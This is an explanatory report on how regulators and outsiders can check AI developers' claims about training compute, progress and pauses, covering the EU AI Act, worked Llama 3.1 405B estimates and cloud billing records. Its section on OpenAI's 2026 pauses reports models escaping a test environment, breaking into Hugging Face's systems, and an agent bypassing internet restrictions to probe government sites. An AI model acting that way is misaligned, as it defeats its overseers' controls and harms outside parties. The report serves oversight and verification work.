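# Verifying developers' claims about the size and progress of training runs

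## What developers claim about a training run and what checking it means

A training run is one continuous effort to produce or improve an AI model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and only a few companies can pay for one. These companies tell the public some things about their runs and must tell regulators a few more, but outsiders mostly have to trust that what they say is true. This matters more than it used to, because some legal duties now apply once a run reaches a certain size, and companies now announce that they have stopped runs for safety reasons.

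Most of the work in a training run is pre-training or reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text (and often code and images) cut into tokens, which are pieces a few characters long. The model predicts the next token, the software measures the error, and a procedure called the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats a great many times. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the optimiser makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and usually of the optimiser's state. Developers keep checkpoints so that a hardware failure loses them hours of work rather than weeks, but a dated checkpoint is also the most direct record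 of how far a run had progressed on a given day.

The usual measure of a training run's size is its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers (FLOP). A cruder measure is the GPU-hour, one AI chip (usually a graphics processor, or GPU) in use for one hour. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires knowing the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak that training achieves.

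Public statements tend to give less information than either measure. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, it said that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported the claim without a FLOP figure, token count or duration. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a full run lasts two to six months. If all 100,000 chips worked throughout, the run would take 144 million to 432 million GPU-hours, a threefold range that does not account for utilisation.

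In 2020, Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could make claims that other people can verify. OpenAI's summary lists the report's ten mechanisms, including third-party audits, audit trails and secure hardware for machine learning. For another, "high-precision compute measurement", the report recommended that one or more laboratories estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail and share what they learned about using the method more widely. A laboratory would measure its own project once, and nobody would check the result. But one of the questions behind the report was how a developer could know that its competitors were following best practice and not cutting corners to get ahead, and a compute figure helps answer that question only if competitors can trust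 it.

Checking involves a prover, who makes a claim about a run, and a verifier, who tests it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It adds that the check must not compromise the system's security or reveal proprietary information, a condition that causes much of the difficulty. The board thought some properties could be checked now or soon, including the amount of compute, how it is divided between training and serving users, and where training data came from. It was far less hopeful about reading a model's inner workings. It also held that self-reporting, on which much recent regulation relies, does not replace outside oversight.

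### Correctness and completeness

A developer can make four kinds of claims about training: how much compute a run has used so far, what data has gone into it, what point it has reached, and that the developer has no undeclared runs.

Claims about compute, data and progress are matters of correctness, which a verifier checks by comparing them with the traces the run has left, such as logs, checkpoints, invoices and electricity bills. One solid contradiction is enough to refute a claim. The comparison is still not easy, and for compute the two sides must agree on what counts before anyone measures anything. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that contributes directly to updating the weights of the deployed model, with specific exclusions. If the developer has another model write training examples, keeping the best of a hundred answers can take ten times as much computing as keeping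 the best of ten, with no visible difference in the data. Erben and colleagues treat this work as closer to making a dataset than to training. A developer who disagreed could honestly report a much larger total for the same run.

The claim that no other run exists is a claim about completeness, which a verifier cannot check by examining the declared run, however carefully. Similarly, an accountant can match every entry in a ledger to its invoice and still miss a sale that nobody entered. To check completeness, the verifier has to list the chips on which a large run could take place and find out what they were all doing. Erben and colleagues similarly distinguish providers who under-report a run from providers who never declare it.

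Claims about correctness and claims about completeness sometimes overlap. If a developer spreads one run over several cloud companies, each company sees only a fraction of it, so detecting a false total means finding the missing parts. Likewise, a developer who says that a run used certain data usually means that it used only those data, which is partly a claim about completeness. Still, searching for hidden data within one known run is a far smaller job than searching for hidden runs anywhere in the world.

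A progress claim such as "the run is 60% done" divides the training completed so far by the training planned. Suppose a developer plans to train on 10 trillion tokens and has processed 6 trillion. If its managers then decide to extend the run to 15 trillion, the same run, with exactly the same weights, is 40% done, even though the earlier figure was honest. A verifier may be able to check the 6 trillion using checkpoints and logs. The 10 trillion was an intention, so a verifier can at most establish what the plan contained on a certain date. It would help if the developer published a short digital fingerprint of the planning document early on, so that it could later show that nobody had rewritten the document. The plan may still change for good reasons.

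The percentage of a run completed is even less informative for RL, because a developer can continue training for as long as the scores keep rising. Erben and colleagues also think that providers could be moving towards persistent training, with continuous updates and no clear start or end, which would leave "percentage complete" without a clear meaning. A verifier would do better to ask for absolute quantities as of a given date, such as tokens processed, optimiser steps taken and FLOP spent.

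### What providers must report in the European Union

The size of a training run has clear legal consequences under the EU's AI Act. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to be a possible systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this much computing costs roughly $7 million.

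Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, and to supply the information that demonstrates this. The duty can therefore arise before a run has finished, or even begun. Article 53(1)(a) requires providers of general-purpose models, whether or not the model meets the threshold, to draw up technical documentation and give relevant parts of it to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation includes the computational resources used in training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time, the design of the model and of its training process, and known or estimated energy consumption. The Annex's 2024 wording also lists the type and provenance of the training data.

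The Act covers compute and data fairly directly. For progress, the items in Annex XI include a total and a duration but no running count. The Act covers completeness only by implication, because a provider that sends the Commission no notification is in effect claiming that it has nothing to notify.

Article 91(1) lets the Commission request documentation and information from providers. Erben and colleagues suggest using it to obtain the figures behind a provider's compute estimate, so that officials can check whether different ways of calculating the total agree. They acknowledge that this would not detect fraudulent reporting. The provider supplies the documents and could invent figures to match a false total. They write that the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify the figures directly.

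Erben and colleagues distinguish six moments at which it might reasonably be said to "become known" to a provider that a model will cross the threshold, from the planning of the data centre to the last day of training.

| Moment | When | What the provider has by then | Drawback as a point for notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate number of weights, maximum available compute | Very high uncertainty |
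| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model architecture, amount of training data, preliminary training plan | Compute estimate still substantially uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings and architecture tested in small trial runs | Some uncertainty; the method may still change |
| Commitment of resources to pre-training | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved chips, working training software | Little time for regulators to prepare |
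| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of compute and utilisation | Money already committed; late for prevention |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final compute, with certainty | Too late for prevention |

They recommend giving notice at the fourth moment, when the provider commits its resources. By then the provider has finished its trial runs and knows which chips it will use and for roughly how long, so it can estimate the run's compute with high confidence. It also hasn't yet spent most of that compute. Notice at the planning stage would give regulators up to a year's warning, but the run might never take place in the form planned. Notice at the end would be exact but too late for prevention.

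The choice also makes the notification easier to test. Erben and colleagues argue that a provider could then submit the number and type of chips for each phase, the utilisation it expects based on its trial runs, the method and assumptions behind its estimate, its shortest and longest scenarios for the run, and a timeline with milestones. The scenarios provide the best available denominator for claims about progress. If the provider declares a range of 60 to 100 days, then day 45 is between 45% and 75% of the way through, and the regulator knows from the start that any percentage is approximate. Erben and colleagues cite parts of Meta's 2024 technical report on its Llama models as an example of such documentation, although the report lacked complete information on the dataset and left out specific timelines.

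The commitment comes between a few days and two weeks before training starts, and Article 52(1) allows up to two weeks for the notification, so a provider could notify the Commission after the run has begun and still be on time. The scheme also relies on training happening in a discrete run. For persistent training, Erben and colleagues would instead trigger notification when the provider decides to adopt a training regime that it projects will cross the threshold within a set time. They would count the compute of both companies when one takes over the other's model and trains it further.

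Their timetable is approximate, and they explain how they arrived at it. Except for the Chinese company DeepSeek, the developers of recent reasoning models had shared no detailed information about their training methods or how they allocated compute. Much of the guidance therefore rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees. It is also advice from outside experts, not the Commission's own reading of Article 52.

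### The United States

The United States had a comparable scheme under Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025. The order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European one. It also required companies to report the existence and location of computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, as Erben and colleagues recount. A cluster running at that peak would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in under twelve days. At the end of September 2026, disclosure requirements for frontier developers were still a proposal, according to Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. Her interview with NPR appears in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*.

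California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI has called for changes that would, among other things, require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, which suggests that the law does not clearly require this now. Such monitoring would cover how a model behaves in training, not how much compute the run has used or how far along it is.

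### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

A company that announces a pause is also making a claim about training runs, that certain runs used no compute for a certain period. The public usually takes this to mean that no equivalent run replaced them either. OpenAI made several such claims in 2026.

In July it emerged that OpenAI models under test had escaped from their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, that it had responded by pausing RL training for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". It said its largest planned RL run was still on hold, as were a significant number of workloads involving Astra, which was then unreleased. The post gave no dates for the two-week pause, and its wording did not rule out continued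 pre-training or training of models that OpenAI did not intend to deploy. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI added that it had restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

A broader halt followed on 25 September, after an agent in a training run had got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that the company would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI had stopped the affected run and would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable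 models. The scope of that pause is unclear. If "with tool-use" applies to all three nouns, ordinary pre-training could have continued, since the model uses no tools in it. If it applies only to inference (running a model to get answers from it), all training of those models stopped.

It is also unclear how long training had been paused before it restarted. On 23 October OpenAI disclosed that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* put the restart 11 days after the pause began. That would put the start of the pause on 20 September, the date of the incident that led OpenAI to stop one particular run. Counting from the general halt that Condon reported gives about six days. The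 two counts may differ only in how they define the pause, but outsiders have no log to check. Late disclosure is also a problem. The public learned of the two-week pause after it was over, and of the October restart three weeks after it happened, so nobody could have checked either claim while it was still current.

Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the pauses or the restart. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra's release, but those plans concerned a release rather than a training run, and being informed of them is not the same as checking them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the August effort looked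 genuine, but he was judging from outside the company. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study the risks of AI systems, had more access. They carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups said, in the Reuters account, that they had not verified the fixes. Their published findings concerned security, not whether the chips had stopped training. Toner's remark that evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily are "a little bit at the mercy of the company" applies here.

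Even true claims about a training run can be hard to confirm from a distance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, includes figures for the week after 7 August, when the company imposed extra restrictions on work with Astra. In the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI commented that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The percentages imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of these GPUs beforehand, and that the total fell by only about 2%. An observer who could count every busy chip in those workloads, but couldn't tell which model each chip was working on, would have seen almost no change.

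## Cross-checking reported compute by arithmetic

The easiest way to test a reported compute figure is to calculate it a second time from different inputs. A verifier can work from the chips that ran the job, or from the model and the data it processed, and the two totals should roughly agree. If they don't, either an input is wrong or the two calculations cover different work.

The hardware estimate is:

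*compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation*

Multiplying the number of chips by the training time in hours gives GPU-hours, which the verifier converts to GPU-seconds. Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that one chip can theoretically perform, and it depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. NVIDIA lists the peak speed of its widely used H100 chip as 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format. Chips run below their peak speed in training because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for other chips. Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed actually achieved, corrects for this. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models.

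The second estimate ignores the chips:

*compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each weight (the backward pass) takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters, which matters for mixture-of-experts models because they send each token through only some of their parameters. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for any one token, the correct figure is 50 billion, and an outsider who knew only the larger number would overestimate the compute twentyfold. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still uses this formula to estimate the compute behind other developers' open models. The formula leaves out some of the work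 of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer.

### Llama 3.1 405B, worked both ways

Few developers have published enough for an outsider to do both sums on a large model. Meta published enough in 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B, so that model is a good example despite its age.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total Meta reported. Erben and colleagues compared this with a more detailed calculation that accounts for sequence length. Most of the training used sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and roughly 5% used sequences of up to 131,000. Their result was 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% more. NVIDIA lists 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for training the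 same model on one sequence. If that sequence is 8,192 tokens long, as in NVIDIA's worked example, the whole run comes to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For the hardware estimate, Meta's model card reports that the 405B model took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, or 111 billion seconds of chip time. The card's more prominent figure of 39.3 million GPU-hours covers three models, so using it by mistake would make the estimate 27% too high. The Llama Team trained in BF16 on up to 16,384 chips and measured between 380 and 430 trillion FLOP per second on each, or 38% to 43% of the peak. At 400 trillion FLOP per second, the run comes to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

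Lost time may explain much of the difference. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, mostly from hardware faults, and reported that the chips spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If Meta's GPU-hours include the unproductive time, the hardware estimate falls to about 4.0 × 10²⁵.

| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | Main inputs | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Short formula | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
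| Detailed formula (Erben and colleagues) | The same, with text lengths | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA's cost per sequence | 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per 8,192 tokens | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, all hours productive | 30.84 million GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOP per second | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, 90% of hours productive | The same, less lost time | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, utilisation unknown | The same GPU-hours at 20% to 60% of peak | 2.2–6.6 × 10²⁵ |

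The two estimates agree closely, but partly because of how utilisation is calculated. NVIDIA's instructions are to multiply the FLOP per sequence by the number of sequences in a training step, then divide by the step's duration, the number of chips and their peak speed. When that expression is put into the hardware formula, the chips and peak speed cancel out, leaving the FLOP per token multiplied by the number of tokens, which is the second formula. So when a developer supplies its own utilisation figure, the two estimates are not really independent.

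The chip count, hours and peak speed do not depend on the model, and together they limit how much compute the run could have used. Meta's chips could have performed at most 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the reported time. Over the usual range of utilisation, they would have performed between 2.2 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even without trusting Meta's utilisation figure, a verifier could conclude that the run was well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

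### Testing a claim about progress

Both formulas can give the compute used partway through a run, one from the tokens processed so far and the other from the GPU-hours used so far.

Suppose a developer repeats the Llama run with all 16,384 chips from the first day, each performing 400 trillion FLOP per second, and with 90% of the time productive. The run would process about 0.21 trillion tokens a day, pass 10²⁵ FLOP around day 20 and finish after about 74 days. This pace is realistic, since dividing Meta's GPU-hours by its largest chip count gives 78 days. By day 40, the developer should have processed about 8.4 trillion tokens, or 54% of the total.

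If the developer claims 12 trillion by then, or 77%, its chips must have averaged 52% of their peak without losing any time. A verifier who had seen trial runs at 41% would have good reason to question the claim, but one who knew only that utilisation usually lies between 20% and 60% would have no grounds to challenge it. This is a reason to obtain the developer's expected utilisation before training starts, as Erben and colleagues propose.

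Two readings of the token count are more useful than one, because the difference between them isn't affected by a slow start or a dispute about when the run began. They would also help test an announced pause. At this pace, two weeks without training means 2.9 trillion fewer tokens, or 19% of the whole run. If a developer announced such a pause but its token counts showed no shortfall, it would have contradicted itself, unless it had added chips or made them work faster.

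Checkpoints usually carry a step number rather than a token count, and converting one into the other requires the batch size, which is the number of tokens in each training step. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled them after 252 million tokens and doubled them again after 2.87 trillion. On that schedule, 15.6 trillion tokens take about 1.15 million steps, which is close to the 1.2 million steps over which the paper says Meta had planned to shrink its weight adjustments. Because later batches were larger, the model had processed only 41% of the tokens halfway through the steps. A developer could truthfully call the run either 50% or 41% complete at that point, so a verifier needs to know the unit as well as the percentage.

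### How much can hide in the margin

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues also cite work from 2022 that found the methods usually agree and differ by a factor of 2 at most.

An apparently honest report can fall outside that range, as those for Meta's smaller models do. If the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family had run at the flagship's 400 trillion FLOP per second, its 1.46 million GPU-hours would amount to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The short formula, with 15 trillion tokens, gives 7.2 × 10²³, about a third as much. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the two estimates are 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 6.3 × 10²⁴, so the first is at the EU threshold and the second is well below it. One innocent explanation is that the smaller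 models ran less efficiently than the 405B model, the only one in the Llama Team's published utilisation table. Another is that their GPU-hours include other work. An official with only the model card could not tell which explanation applies.

Because honest estimates vary, Erben and colleagues set a high threshold: they would treat a gap of more than ten times as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. A smaller gap could still count against the provider if the figures conflicted with something else it had disclosed, and the regulator could ask for the inputs. Even so, the margin is very wide. A developer with a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report its hardware estimate honestly and give 3.9 × 10²⁴ for the other estimate, and the two figures would be just under ten times apart. The difference between them is equivalent to about 24 million GPU-hours, or 16,384 chips running for two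 months.

Whether this developer escapes the EU's rules would depend on how the regulator combines the two numbers. In their study's main text, Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ and leaves the model above the threshold. In the annex they recommend the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller number and puts the model below the threshold, at 7.1 × 10²⁴. If the two numbers could differ by up to a factor of 10, a developer could bring a run of about 3.2 × 10²⁵ under the threshold with the geometric mean and one of 5.5 × 10²⁵ with the harmonic mean. If the regulator challenged every gap above a factor of 2, the largest such runs would fall to about 1.4 and 1.5 × 10²⁵, but it would also have to question models like Meta's 8B. Classifying models by the higher of the two estimates would remove the advantage of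 understating just one.

### Energy, benchmark scores and accounts

A third figure from a different source makes a false total harder to maintain. Erben and colleagues suggest starting from energy. Dividing the electricity used by the power each chip draws gives chip-hours for the hardware formula. Meta's model card lists 700 watts per GPU, so the 405B run would have used about 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the GPUs alone, before cooling and the rest of the servers. A developer that reported a run a tenth that size would have to account for the rest of the electricity.

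Published energy figures are often a weak check on reported compute, because developers may have calculated them from it. Meta's card also gives greenhouse gas emissions for its three models: 420, 2,040 and 8,930 tonnes. Dividing each by the model's GPU-hours and by 700 watts gives about 0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Meta therefore seems to have calculated the emissions from the GPU-hours, in which case they cannot confirm the GPU-hours. Figures reported under the EU's documentation rules could have the same problem, because the rules accept "known or estimated" energy consumption. An electricity company's meter reading would be an independent check if the site ran little else at the time.

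Benchmark scores might also be used to estimate compute. The Llama Team trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, then measured how the probability the models gave to correct answers rose with compute and how that probability related to test accuracy. They extrapolated over four orders of magnitude to forecast their large model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and underestimated it only slightly. Erben and colleagues propose doing the reverse, estimating a model's training compute from its scores. A regulator could spot-check models whose reported compute was well below the threshold and investigate those that scored surprisingly well.

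Outsiders would get much rougher answers than Meta did, because Meta knew its own training data and had small models to calibrate with. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model averages 2.8 points more than Meta's Llama 3 8B on seven benchmarks, with about half the compute. Scores also flatten near the top. Llama 3.1 405B took 4.4 times as many GPU-hours as the 70B model and scored 85.2 instead of 79.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. At that rate, doubling the compute adds less than three points.

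Reasoning training, which uses RL to teach a model to work through problems at length, has further weakened the connection between compute and test scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Anyone who used the old relationship to infer compute from o1-high's score would have greatly overestimated the size of the run. A developer can also deliberately make a model underperform, and outsiders can't test a model during training unless the developer gives them access to a checkpoint.

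Company accounts are a useful check because false figures in them carry penalties under other laws, and auditors examine at least the annual ones. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is the best recent example. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that free access to the Claude models took at most $640 million more, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. It doesn't report whether an auditor had checked these half-year figures.

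Such numbers set only a very high ceiling on what the whole company could have trained. At $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, $5.93 billion would buy about 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use less than half a percent of that. Anthropic also treats its computing power as one shared resource, does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, and gives no breakdown by type of chip. The accounts would also be a poor test of a pause, because Anthropic records the expense as capacity becomes available, so idle chips cost it about as much as busy ones.

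### What counts as training compute

The totals in all these checks also depend on which computation each side includes. In doubtful cases, Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it updates the weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. To limit paperwork, they would let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for it.

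Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the number format matters only for choosing the right peak speed. Choosing the wrong one can double or halve the hardware estimate for an H100. When a chip handles jobs in different formats at once, they would use the peak speed of the smallest format, which tends to overstate the total. Their treatment of experimental models with one-bit weights is less convincing. They suggest that the 6 in the short formula could fall to 0.16, which would cut the reported total by a factor of 38 for the same parameters and tokens. But they derive the 0.16 from the energy each operation uses, not from a count of operations.

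RL creates a larger gap, because the model must produce its attempts before it can learn from them. Erben and colleagues count this work, since the attempts depend on the model's current state. They show how large it can be with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on that move took about 10¹¹. For a language model, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the model generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, the short formula covers only 6 of every 26 operations. The hardware formula covers all of them if the chip count includes the chips that generate the attempts.

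Post-training compute mattered little for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta did not refine with large-scale reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the model on example answers used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months.

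Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, towards cumulative compute. Erben and colleagues would leave it out if the data are reusable. Including it can add substantially to the total. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", can change the total even more. *Scaling with Collapse* puts the training of Google's Gemma 3 12B itself at 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the teacher's forward passes raises the total to 2.46 × 10²⁴, and also adding the teacher's own training raises it to 5.80 × 10²⁴, more than four times the first figure. Erben and colleagues would count the forward passes but not the training of a teacher that already existed, which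 corresponds to the middle figure.

If a developer combines ten earlier models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide compute, but had seen no evidence of this. When a model is trained continuously, a verifier can still apply both formulas to the interval between two dates, but calculating the cumulative total also requires an agreed starting point and the compute already used to produce the weights at that point. Erben and colleagues also exclude abandoned branches of a run, while a developer's GPU-hour records may well include them.

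### Figures invented to agree

Most of these checks can catch an honest mistake or a careless lie, but they are much weaker against a developer that changes all its figures together. If a developer divided both the tokens and the GPU-hours of the Llama run by five, the short formula would give 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hardware formula 8.9 × 10²⁴. Both estimates would now be below the EU threshold, and they would differ by the same percentage as before. An energy figure calculated from the false GPU-hours would also be consistent with them. The model would score better than its reported compute suggested, but unusually good data could also explain that.

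The parameter count is harder to fake when a developer releases the weights, as Meta did, because anyone can download the model and count its parameters. But developers release weights only after training, and no one can tell from the weights how many tokens the model was trained on. While a run is in progress, the verifier needs at least one input that the developer did not supply, such as the number of GPU-hours a cloud company billed the developer for.

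## Usage records from cloud providers

Companies that rent out AI chips record how many each customer rents and for how long, so that they can bill for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using these records to check what AI developers tell regulators. The proposal is modelled on banking, where private companies that handle money also keep records, verify their customers' identities and ask about suspicious transactions. The main advantage is that the figures come from a second company, so a developer that reported false GPU-hours would need its supplier to report the same false number.

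### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of several more. They sorted the information a provider could have about a customer into five groups.

| Records | Examples | Does the provider have them? | Can the customer falsify them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
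| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing how the job runs, which probably slows it |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | As for the cluster |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

Network records add considerably to what a provider can learn from billing records. A large training run uses thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so if a customer's machines lacked fast links to each other, they probably weren't working on the same run. Traffic in and out of the data centre also helps distinguish training from serving customers. A model that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the outside world, while a training run in one building needs little outside traffic. Heavy traffic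 to another site could mean that chips there are part of the run.

Cloud providers can hold these records without studying them. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' workloads, partly for privacy, although they have the technical ability. The providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed said they often collected data on clusters and machines and used that data to understand workloads and improve their service.

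### From rental records to a signed statement

In the scheme that Heim and colleagues describe, the provider compares a customer's usage with what the customer has reported and tells the regulator about any mismatch. It would be a short step from there to an attestation, a signed statement that the customer used at most a certain amount of compute. (A chip can also sign an attestation, which is a different technique.)

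Suppose a developer rents 2,000 servers with eight H100 chips each for 90 days. The provider first confirms which legal entity holds the account and looks for other accounts with the same owner. It then adds up the time it assigned each server to the customer, which comes to 34.6 million GPU-hours. Multiplying by the chips' peak speed, as in the hardware formula but without the utilisation term, gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the 16-bit format and 2.5 × 10²⁶ in the 8-bit format. The provider can't see which format the customer's code used, so the larger number is the safe maximum. The provider then dates and signs the statement. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but readers must still trust the provider for its accuracy.

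Heim and colleagues would also multiply by an assumed utilisation. This makes the figure more realistic but turns it from a maximum into an estimate. If the provider assumes 34% and the customer achieves 43%, the customer has used about a quarter more computation than the provider states. It would be better to leave utilisation out or to measure it. Counters on each chip record the operations it carries out, and the flow of data to and from memory gives a second indication. Power draw gives a third, but it needs calibrating for each device because it does not rise in proportion to work done.

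If the measurements show that the chips averaged 40% of their 16-bit peak, the total falls to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still only an upper bound for any one run. The total would be the same whether the customer used the chips for one large run, several small ones or serving a finished model. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, likewise say that rental records and measured activity both give only an upper bound.

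An upper bound can expose exaggeration. If a developer claims that its run has passed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its only supplier certifies that it could have used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ so far, the claim is false. But regulators mostly worry about understatement, which the bound does little to detect. For example, the developer with 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of measured use could report a run of 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold, and say that the rest went on experiments and serving customers, without contradicting the provider's statement.

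The bound can rule out a large training run by a small customer. A company that rents 500 H100s for 100 days cannot exceed 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP even at full 8-bit speed, so it cannot have crossed the EU threshold on those chips. Companies that can afford frontier training rent far too much computing power for the bound to rule out such a run.

An announced pause is similarly hard to verify. Rental records, like company accounts, look the same whether the chips are busy or idle. Measurements of chip activity would not reveal that a developer had switched to other models, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

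### Telling training from other work

To catch an understatement, the provider has to work out how much of the customer's usage was training, a task called workload classification. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider first list which of its hardware configurations are large enough for frontier training, which may be very few. It would then collect examples of different jobs on each configuration and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers would declare what they were doing, and the provider would check the declarations automatically and follow up on doubtful cases. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them.

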